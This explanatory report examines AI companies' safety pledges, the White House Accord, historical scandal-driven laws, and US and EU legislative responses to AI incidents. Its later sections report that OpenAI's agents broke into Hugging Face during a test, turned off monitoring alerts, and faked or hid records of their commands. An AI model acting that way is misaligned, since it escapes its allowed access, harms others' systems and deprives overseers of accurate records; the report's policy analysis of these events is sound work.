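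Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

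Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman answered that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had let in six researchers from the non-profit METR, who have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal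 was justified.

These terms had been in doubt earlier that week, when Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an unnamed person who said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. But SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

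Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike banks, which can't choose their regulator, AI companies choose their evaluators. The ratio of staff to examiners is also very different, with nearly 900 Anthropic employees for each evaluator. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up. Krell still thought the access was a real step forward, and another security specialist hoped it would become standard.

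OpenAI had moved more slowly. It had allowed a pilot review, but in mid-October UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version of permanent access as a promise.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest participation of any of these commitments. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term he has told federal agencies to use for AI. Companies that train and release the most advanced models agreed to have four layers of checks:

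- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Three of the four layers are internal governance, the kind of check that failed in the scandals. The outside audit is the most important addition, but according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. So a company could choose a friendly auditor or an easy test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

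The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. However, the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. Most of the public evidence of what the signatories have done since then is about Anthropic, whose arrangement with METR is an example of the third layer in practice.

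### Would the promises calm the public?

If the environmental findings apply to AI, the Accord should reduce the demand for strict regulation more than Anthropic's evaluator pledge does. Nearly every leading American developer signed it, and it contains few commitments that an outsider could catch a company breaking. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the Accord "should give people more confidence" in each company's technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

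But promises only work if people believe them, and most American voters distrusted AI companies to regulate themselves even before the first scandal. In Kolcava's terms, a promise from a distrusted company might hardly raise L. Anthropic had also dropped its best-known safety promise seven months before it signed the Accord. Most people may not have heard of the Accord either, in which case it can't have reassured them.

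The polls show no obvious drop in demand for regulation after the Accord was signed. Navigator Research found more support for regulation in October than in the previous December, and more people considered AI a priority than in September. But OpenAI was still disclosing incidents in October and an election was approaching, so demand might have risen even faster without the Accord.

An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could tell all participants about the Hugging Face break-in, then randomly assign some to read that OpenAI alone had promised outside audits, some to read that all the leading companies had, and the rest to read nothing more. They would need to ask about two laws, one that makes the four layers compulsory and a stricter one that lets a regulator block a model. If the two environmental findings hold for AI, reading about the Accord should increase support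 for the first law and reduce support for the second.

The Accord could also affect politicians more than voters. Officials who dislike regulation can cite it when people demand action. Trump did this, but he had already rejected new safety rules, so the Accord can't have changed his mind.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Some of the companies making these promises also say that promises are not enough. Anthropic supported bills in California, New York and Illinois that would make AI companies disclose more about safety. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was insufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder reports that he compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly.

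On 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them and the steps Anthropic is already taking. The table compares the two.

| What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before public release, and when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports and discloses incidents |
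| Tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with an authority able to block a model | Lets some outsiders test and publish, but decides for itself whether to go ahead |
| Independent evaluators with employee-like access | Has admitted six METR researchers |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve the next generation, which an authority could extend | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
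| Safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, with an authority able to stop training or release | Has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will judge in January whether it is ready |

Anthropic has taken some action under every heading, but the proposed law is much stricter. The waiting period would be at least four times as long, and a public authority would make the final decision.

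The law Amodei proposes would restrict his own company, which is the best evidence that he means what he says. It would let officials stop Anthropic from training a model, even one it never planned to sell. He also wants states to keep the power to pass tougher rules in many areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have followed the AI rules. A company that wanted a weak federal law to protect it would normally oppose both. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate, acknowledges that Amodei opposes broadly overriding state laws.

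Amodei has also been fairly consistent. The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, notes that he made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and once it was leading. That is good evidence against the idea that he began to support regulation only after Anthropic took the lead. The defense is weaker for his call to slow down, which dates from September 2026. Amodei wrote then that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. That may be true, but he still began asking everyone to slow down when his own company had the most to gain from freezing the companies' ranking.

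On the strategic reading, a leading company favors a binding law because slowing every developer protects its lead, whereas slowing down alone would let rivals gain on it. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fits the strategic reading, but a sincere executive who wanted to be careful and feared being overtaken could say the same.

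Rules can also keep out newcomers that can't afford audits and lawyers. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This protects small start-ups, but a challenger would have to pay the full cost of compliance just as it began to catch up. He acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture.

The timing of Amodei's essay also supports the strategic reading. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. When a law looks likely anyway, a company does better to offer its own draft than to oppose everyone else's. The essay was also Amodei's first major publication since Anthropic went public. Earlier that month, the company released two new frontier models, Claude Fable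 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

"AI companies want regulation" can describe support for anything from a compulsory report to an agency with the power to stop a product. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The proposal would require outside evaluation of the most capable models. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead once a deadline had passed. Google has also published a proposal, according to the policy group ARI, which has one of its own.

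These requests could increase demand for law even if they are selfish. A voter who hears an AI executive say that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself has less reason to find the Accord reassuring. But if people support a rule because companies have already accepted it, as Dana and Nadler's results suggest, they might settle for the version the companies wrote.

A company's response to a bill it didn't write is better evidence of its motives than an essay. It could support a bill stricter than its own proposal, or it could publicly favour regulation while its lobbyists get the power to block a model taken out of the bill. Anthropic's support for the state bills is some evidence of sincerity, but those bills mainly required disclosure, which restricts a company far less than a regulator that can stop its training.

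## When have scandals in other industries produced new law?

Companies usually have more influence over regulation than voters do, because few voters follow the details and lobbyists are paid to. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain why a government suddenly acts on a problem it has ignored for years. He thought three conditions had to be met at the same time: officials recognise the problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political moment is favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and how hard organised interests resist.

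John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* divides policymaking into three streams of problems, proposals and politics. These usually develop separately, and specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power is interested. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, often briefly. Advocates, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", then present the proposal they already favoured as the solution to the current problem.

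A scandal can get a problem recognised and make the political moment more favourable, but it rarely produces a workable proposal, so a lot depends on what proposals already exist. Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* reports an example from Taeku Lee. About 200 food-safety bills had failed in the US Congress before Upton Sinclair exposed the meatpacking industry in *The Jungle* in 1906. President Theodore Roosevelt signed new legislation within months.

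### Three laws that followed a scandal

| Law | What existed before the scandal | Main advocates | Time to become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A full draft, published in January 2012 | Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, and Jan Philipp Albrecht, who steered the bill through the European Parliament | Nearly three years after the Snowden leaks |
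| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company accounts and auditors | Decades of proposals | Senator Paul Sarbanes and his committee staff | Under eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and five weeks after WorldCom's disclosure |
| Dodd-Frank Act, on banks | A bill that the House of Representatives had passed | Senators Christopher Dodd and Carl Levin, and Representative Barney Frank | Twelve weeks after the Goldman Sachs hearing, but almost two years after the 2008 crash |

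The GDPR was in trouble before Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013. The draft required companies to get people's explicit consent before collecting their data, and it allowed fines of up to 2 percent of a company's global income. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) reports that members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 3,000 amendments. Some members copied companies' lobbying positions into their amendments, according to Good Authority (2018). The day before the leaks, Reding could promise only that she would accept nothing weaker than the existing 1995 law.

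Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers in the five biggest EU countries and found that coverage tripled after the leaks. That October, the committee in charge approved a stricter text with one vote against. The full Parliament passed it the following March with 621 votes in favour and about ten against. The final law kept the duty to tell customers about data breaches, which many companies had wanted to drop.

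Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, also conclude that the leaks saved the GDPR from being watered down, but they trace the strong first draft to data protection advocates inside the European Commission. Nobody can observe how Parliament would have voted without Snowden, but the change in the amendments is good evidence of his influence.

A scandal can evidently help a bill that would not have prevented it. This scandal was mainly about government spying, while the GDPR restricts companies. The head of DigitalEurope, a trade association, complained that Reding was confusing the two. He had a point, but it didn't help him, because the documents had made technology companies look like partners in the spying.

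Enron, a large American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had misstated its earnings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting and other work for Enron than from checking its accounts. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Race to Restore Confidence*, official inquiries had raised concerns about such conflicts of interest for 30 years. In 2000 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had tried to restrict consulting by auditors, but Congress resisted.

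Until then, the accounting profession had largely policed itself through an oversight board that it paid for and that had no legal power. All five board members resigned in January 2002, after the SEC's new chairman announced, without consulting them, a plan to replace the board. The board's chairman thought the plan would give the profession more power to discipline itself rather than put it under outside oversight.

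Enron's collapse alone did not produce a strict law. In April 2002 the House passed a bill that reformers considered too weak. The Senate Banking Committee approved Senator Sarbanes's tougher version 17 to 4 on 18 June (Congressional Record, 2002), but Senate leaders had no time to debate it before September. Its supporters feared that by then the stock market would have recovered and public anger would have faded.

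A week after the committee vote, the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0 within three weeks. On 25 July the House and Senate approved the final version by 423–3 and 99–0, according to Nelson (2022), *SEC Historical Society panel discusses the making of a corporate governance law*. The SEC Historical Society's *WorldCom and the Rush to Legislate* argues that if the scandals had ended with Enron, the milder House bill would probably have become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002), written a month after the signing, also describes a reform that had lost momentum before WorldCom's announcement.

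The WorldCom scandal was one of several causes of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Paul Sarbanes chaired the Senate Banking Committee only because a Republican senator had left his party in 2001, which gave Democrats control of the Senate. Congressional elections were due in November 2002, and the Dow Jones index fell by almost a quarter between late April and late July. The scandals probably caused some of that fall, which makes their influence on the law even harder to isolate.

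The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect auditors, stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. It turned parts of internal governance into outside regulation. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, calls the Act low-quality legislation that Congress passed quickly in a crisis without looking at the relevant research. Her clearest example is company loans to executives. The original Senate bill would have required companies to disclose these loans, but the final law banned them, even though many of the loans helped executives buy shares and so gave them a stake in the company's success.

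The Dodd-Frank Act was further along when its decisive scandal came. The House had passed a version in December 2009, but Senate Republicans were holding up debate to weaken the bill. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts how Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours on 27 April 2010. His staff had searched some two million of the bank's emails and found employees calling an investment they had sold to clients a "shitty deal". The bank's finance chief said this was "very unfortunate to have on email" when asked how he felt about it.

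The Republicans gave way within days of the hearing. Culpepper also credits Levin with making the law tougher on banks that trade on their own account. But the SEC had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days before the hearing, and senators from the two parties were already negotiating. The hearing may have ended the deadlock or only sped up a deal that was coming anyway.

Levin's hearing also gave the press a simple story about a complicated industry. In an experiment in Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, people who read about Goldman's chief executive, presented as the face of banking, wanted more regulation than a control group did. In the FTX case, by contrast, people who blamed the founder seldom blamed missing rules. Villains may strengthen the case for regulating an industry if they seem typical of it and weaken the case if they seem exceptional.

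### When Congress did not act

Snowden's leaks caused outrage in the United States too, but no privacy bill was pending there. Culpepper told Grossmann that officials in the Obama administration were still discussing what to do. By the time they had a proposal, consultations with technology companies had reduced it to little more than self-regulation. Neither the companies nor privacy campaigners liked it, and it did not become law.

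The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 led California, though not Congress, to pass a privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was collecting signatures to put a privacy measure to a public vote. Once the scandal broke, legislators expected him to win, so they passed their own law, which they could amend later. When companies began to weaken it, Mactaggart put a second measure on the ballot, which lawmakers could strengthen but not weaken. About 56 percent of voters approved it in 2020. Technology companies then promoted milder laws in other states, and Culpepper says that Amazon wrote the one Virginia adopted.

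In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress thousands of internal documents. Some described research suggesting that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Senators of both parties praised her but had not agreed on a bill. Two of them introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, almost three years after the disclosures, but it lapsed without a House vote. The European Union was already negotiating its Digital Services Act when Haugen addressed the European Parliament, and the act became law in 2022.

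The FTX scandal damaged an existing proposal, a Senate bill from August 2022 that would have put much of the cryptocurrency trade under a federal regulator. Sam Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, so when his exchange collapsed that November, his support made it look suspect. Congress did pass a major cryptocurrency law in 2025, the GENIUS Act, but it covers stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. It did little about FTX's offence, which was secretly using its customers' money. Much of the industry wanted the law and had spent heavily on the 2024 elections.

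### *Billionaire Backlash* and its critics

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee call corporate scandals "one of the few forces capable of upsetting the comfortable capture of government". They think many voters already resent the power of big companies but don't act on it, partly because other issues crowd it out and each voter can do little alone. A scandal lets these voters learn the same thing at once and see that others are angry too. Politicians can usually predict poll results and what lobbyists will say, but they can't predict this kind of anger, so they fear it.

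The media scholar Dave Karpf sees the book as an update of Kingdon, with scandals as the events that open policy windows. The book's account also depends heavily on policy entrepreneurs like Reding and Mactaggart. Culpepper says the main quality they share is tenacity.

One objection is that successful cases are easy to find in hindsight. The book also covers failures, including FTX and Exxon, but it can't show how often scandals produce law because nobody has a full list of scandals. Lee calls the project "possibilistic", meaning it studies how unusual outcomes can happen and leaves their likelihood to other research. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives campaigners little idea of whether the next scandal will help.

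The theory has also needed adjusting to fit the failures. Culpepper and Lee expect scandals to work best on hard issues, where voters have no firm views. They class American climate policy as an easy issue, since most people know what their party thinks, and this explains why the Exxon revelations changed nothing. But cryptocurrency is a very hard issue, since over 70 percent of the people they surveyed said they knew little about it, and the FTX scandal still produced no shared demand for a rule. They attribute this to left-wing and right-wing media telling different stories. They may well be right, but they added this condition to explain a failure, so the theory needs testing on new cases.

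Another objection is that companies regain their influence after a scandal. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank, among them Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Culpepper expects such rollbacks, and told Kempf that governments will almost inevitably over-regulate after a scandal and then remove the rules that work badly. Kempf doubted it was that easy, because governments often leave a bad rule in place and add new ones on top. The history supports both worries. Lobbyists may get a useful rule removed because it costs a powerful industry money, while a clumsy one survives because nobody has a strong reason to fight it.

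Prospect asks whether scandals can still produce new law. The book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old, and since then the media have fragmented and party loyalties have hardened. Karpf adds that billionaires now own many of the outlets that would have to expose them. He points to the Ellison family's purchase of CBS, which broadcasts the investigative programme *60 Minutes*, though he doesn't name a corporate scandal that an owner has buried. California's 2020 vote is a more recent success, but it depended on a ballot procedure that Congress doesn't have.

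### What to look for after an AI scandal

With so few cases, nobody can say which conditions a scandal needs and which merely happened to be present. The comparison does suggest five that can be checked after a scandal at an AI company:

- **A bill was already written.** Its text was public before the scandal, and a legislature with the power to pass it was considering it. Support from the disgraced company counts against the bill's chances.
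- **Somebody could force a decision.** A sponsor chaired the right committee, could summon witnesses or had enough signatures for a public vote.
- **The pressure lasted until the vote.** Either lawmakers voted within a few months, or a new revelation arrived before interest faded, as WorldCom's did.
- **Both parties blamed a missing rule.** If one side's politicians and media blame a bad executive and the other side's blame weak regulation, the scandal looks more like FTX.
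- **Opponents gave way.** Legislators who had been blocking the bill let it through, or companies stopped fighting it.

Even if all five hold, the law might have passed anyway. The best check is to compare the last draft before the scandal with the final law. If the law has stricter duties, larger penalties or fewer exemptions, and legislators dropped amendments that companies had been winning, the scandal probably made a difference. If the text hardly changed and the vote came when it was already due, the scandal may have added little beyond publicity.

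## Have scandals at AI companies led to binding rules?

Several laws on advanced AI have passed since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but a law can follow a scandal without being influenced by it. Three questions help to show whether a scandal had any influence: was the measure already pending when the scandal broke, did lawmakers cite the scandal, and would the text have dealt with the failure the scandal revealed?

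A scandal can be the reason a pending bill passes or becomes stronger, as the Snowden leaks were for Europe's privacy law. When lawmakers cite a scandal, it shows only that they found it useful, because politicians will use almost any event to promote a bill they already support. The bill's text is better evidence of whether the scandal influenced it. If legislators wrote a rule because AI agents broke out of a test, the rule should apply to tests, but one of the main proposals since July 2026 mostly doesn't cover them.

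### Europe's AI Act and the OpenAI board crisis

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the board crisis. According to CEPA, ChatGPT's arrival shocked legislators into toughening the act. The European Parliament wanted duties for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. By October 2023, negotiators were moving towards a compromise that would put extra duties on only the most powerful models.

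France, Germany and Italy then objected because they wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in protest shortly before Altman's dismissal, according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*. The crisis at OpenAI didn't change the three governments' position that week. On 20 November, three days after the dismissal, they shared a joint paper backing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the risks came from how people used AI rather than from the technology itself, and that Europe's rules should help its own developers compete.

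Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI gave supporters of binding rules a new argument. Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quotes Brando Benifei as saying that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements." Benifei was already leading the European Parliament's negotiations for binding rules, so he had not changed sides. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Reuters that the industry's lack of transparency and its dependence on a few influential companies showed the need for regulation.

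The negotiators reached a deal in the second week of December. Developers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The deal kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply, but the duties themselves are legally binding, and companies can be fined for breaching them.

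The board crisis was at most part of the reason for the deal. The deal looks much like the compromise taking shape in October, so the scandal may have helped negotiators return to it, but it didn't add a new kind of rule. CEPA suggested at the time that negotiators might point out that even OpenAI's board shared their fears. Showing that this argument worked would require evidence that it made one of the three governments give way, and they had other reasons to settle. Spain wanted a deal before its EU presidency ended that month, and European Parliament elections were six months away.

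The Act also does little about what went wrong at OpenAI. It has no rules on who may dismiss a chief executive or what a chief executive must tell the board. Its testing and reporting duties apply regardless of how a board behaves. That may be a better safeguard than a stronger board, but Parliament had wanted such duties before the crisis.

In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The scandal didn't stop the delay, but the delay was hardly a response to the break-in, since the Commission had proposed it the previous November and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

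### Whistleblower laws after OpenAI's exit agreements

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed it. In August, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in support of the bill, saying they had left OpenAI because they had lost trust in it.

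Legislators still weakened the bill that same month. They dropped a planned state agency and a provision that would have let the attorney general sue a company for careless safety practices before those practices caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The exit agreements had given supporters a good example of why staff needed protection, but Newsom's main objection was unrelated to staff.

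Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents to the state and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. It also forbids developers to use contracts to stop some employees from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager.

This clause only partly addresses OpenAI's exit agreements, which had mainly banned public criticism. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, but it doesn't protect such criticism, so it would give little help to a former employee who wanted to speak to journalists.

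SB 53 goes further on broken safety promises, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore discourages companies from secretly breaking their promises, but it would not stop one from openly withdrawing a pledge like Anthropic's promise to pause.

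Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 is most closely linked to the exit agreements. Grassley had written to OpenAI in August 2024 about contracts that might silence its staff. His bipartisan bill would ban retaliation against people who report dangers or violations at AI companies and prevent employers from making staff sign those rights away. But a bill can stall even when it responds directly to a scandal. In September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo said he hadn't yet seen a serious AI bill come to the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

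New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the usual 15 days under California's SB 53. Unlike the California law, it has no whistleblower clause.

Two other California bills from early 2025 dealt with outside checks. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify developers' safety practices, and its original version offered certified companies some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of independence. Both bills are more than a year older than the Hugging Face break-in, so the calls for compulsory audits after the attack revived an existing idea.

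### Would the state laws have covered Hugging Face?

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents began their attack. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same words. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states' laws probably don't cover the attack.

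Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth has several conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

- the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour;
- its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it, so the break-in arguably meets the second condition. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone or had just used every available means to finish their task. METR later found that they had looked for ways to change or hide records of what they did. About 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of the agents' commands, though METR described the faking as small-scale, according to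 MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). These findings make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

OpenAI's agents turned off alerts during coding tasks, which comes close to the definition's fourth category because they interfered with the company's monitoring outside a test of that behaviour. The edits to the German wiki and the visit to the Medicare portal caused no injury and would meet the definition only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

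Reporting the break-in might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that the laws require little more than the date and a short summary. They propose requiring companies to report surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and letting regulators demand details afterwards. They also want governments to see more of what companies do with unreleased models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had never sold.

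The three legislatures had prepared for deaths and billion-dollar damage, but the 2026 incidents mostly involved smaller harms that companies took months to notice or admit. The reporting duties were too narrow to require companies to disclose these harms.

### What Congress proposed after the break-in

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident. They had already published much of its content on 4 June in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, so the timing alone doesn't show that the bill was a reaction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft at the time, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill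 introduced in House*, also traces the FRONTIER Act to that broader draft.

The bill would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal on AI so far, but criticizes Washington for treating the break-in as an embarrassing mistake that needed no new law.

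Some legislators did want to change the bill because of the attack. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, proposed adding explicit rules on containment, meaning how companies keep a model inside its test environment. He said the existing text assumed that companies would contain their models and encouraged outsiders to check (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Defense One, 2026). If Congress adopted his change, that would be better evidence of the scandal's influence than the bill's date, because the change would address a weakness that the break-in exposed.

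The Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu supports, became public in the same week. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. In an opinion article on the website of Lieu's office, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are the main argument for such a law. But TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the bill generally covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the government might not have been able to issue an emergency order.

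Legislators may have excluded tests for a good reason. Companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests to learn how to prevent it, and they would have less reason to look hard for it if every bad result could bring a shutdown order. The exception could instead apply only while a test stays contained, so that the government could act as soon as an agent reached someone else's computer.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar offered the most drastic response. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (Boston 25 News) reports that their bill would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (Washington Examiner) reports that Casar had already called for slower development and quotes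 him calling the break-in "extremely alarming".

The consumer group Public Citizen similarly argued in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), dated 29 July, that the break-in showed the danger of letting private companies run such tests without enforceable standards.

None of this produced a law in the months that followed. House leaders would have had to send the original draft to as many as eight committees, so its authors divided it into 11 bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved all the bills sent to it, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went instead to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

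### Investigations under existing law

Individual senators could seek information from OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, demanded documents from the company, alleging that it had known its agents were misbehaving and let the test continue. The METR assessment he cited didn't establish when OpenAI knew. It mainly covered what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and Hawley gave its limits as a reason for his inquiry. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they needed to judge its models' risks.

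An inquiry like Hawley's can expose facts and embarrass a company, but it can't impose a safety rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had been investigating since earlier in the year. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in prompted it.

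Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported. It also asked for marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC can act against companies that mislead their customers, so a company could face legal trouble if it advertised a voluntary safety promise and then broke it. A company that promised less would face less of this risk.

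California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, could lead to binding requirements sooner than any federal bill. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company, partly under older public nuisance law. An order would bind only OpenAI, and a court would have to find that the company had broken the law. The case is still a clear example of a scandal leading to official action, because the complaint is largely about the break-in and what OpenAI did before it.

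### The campaign to override state laws

While legislators debated stronger rules after the 2026 incidents, the White House was trying to remove some existing state rules, an effort that began well before the break-in. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department group to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

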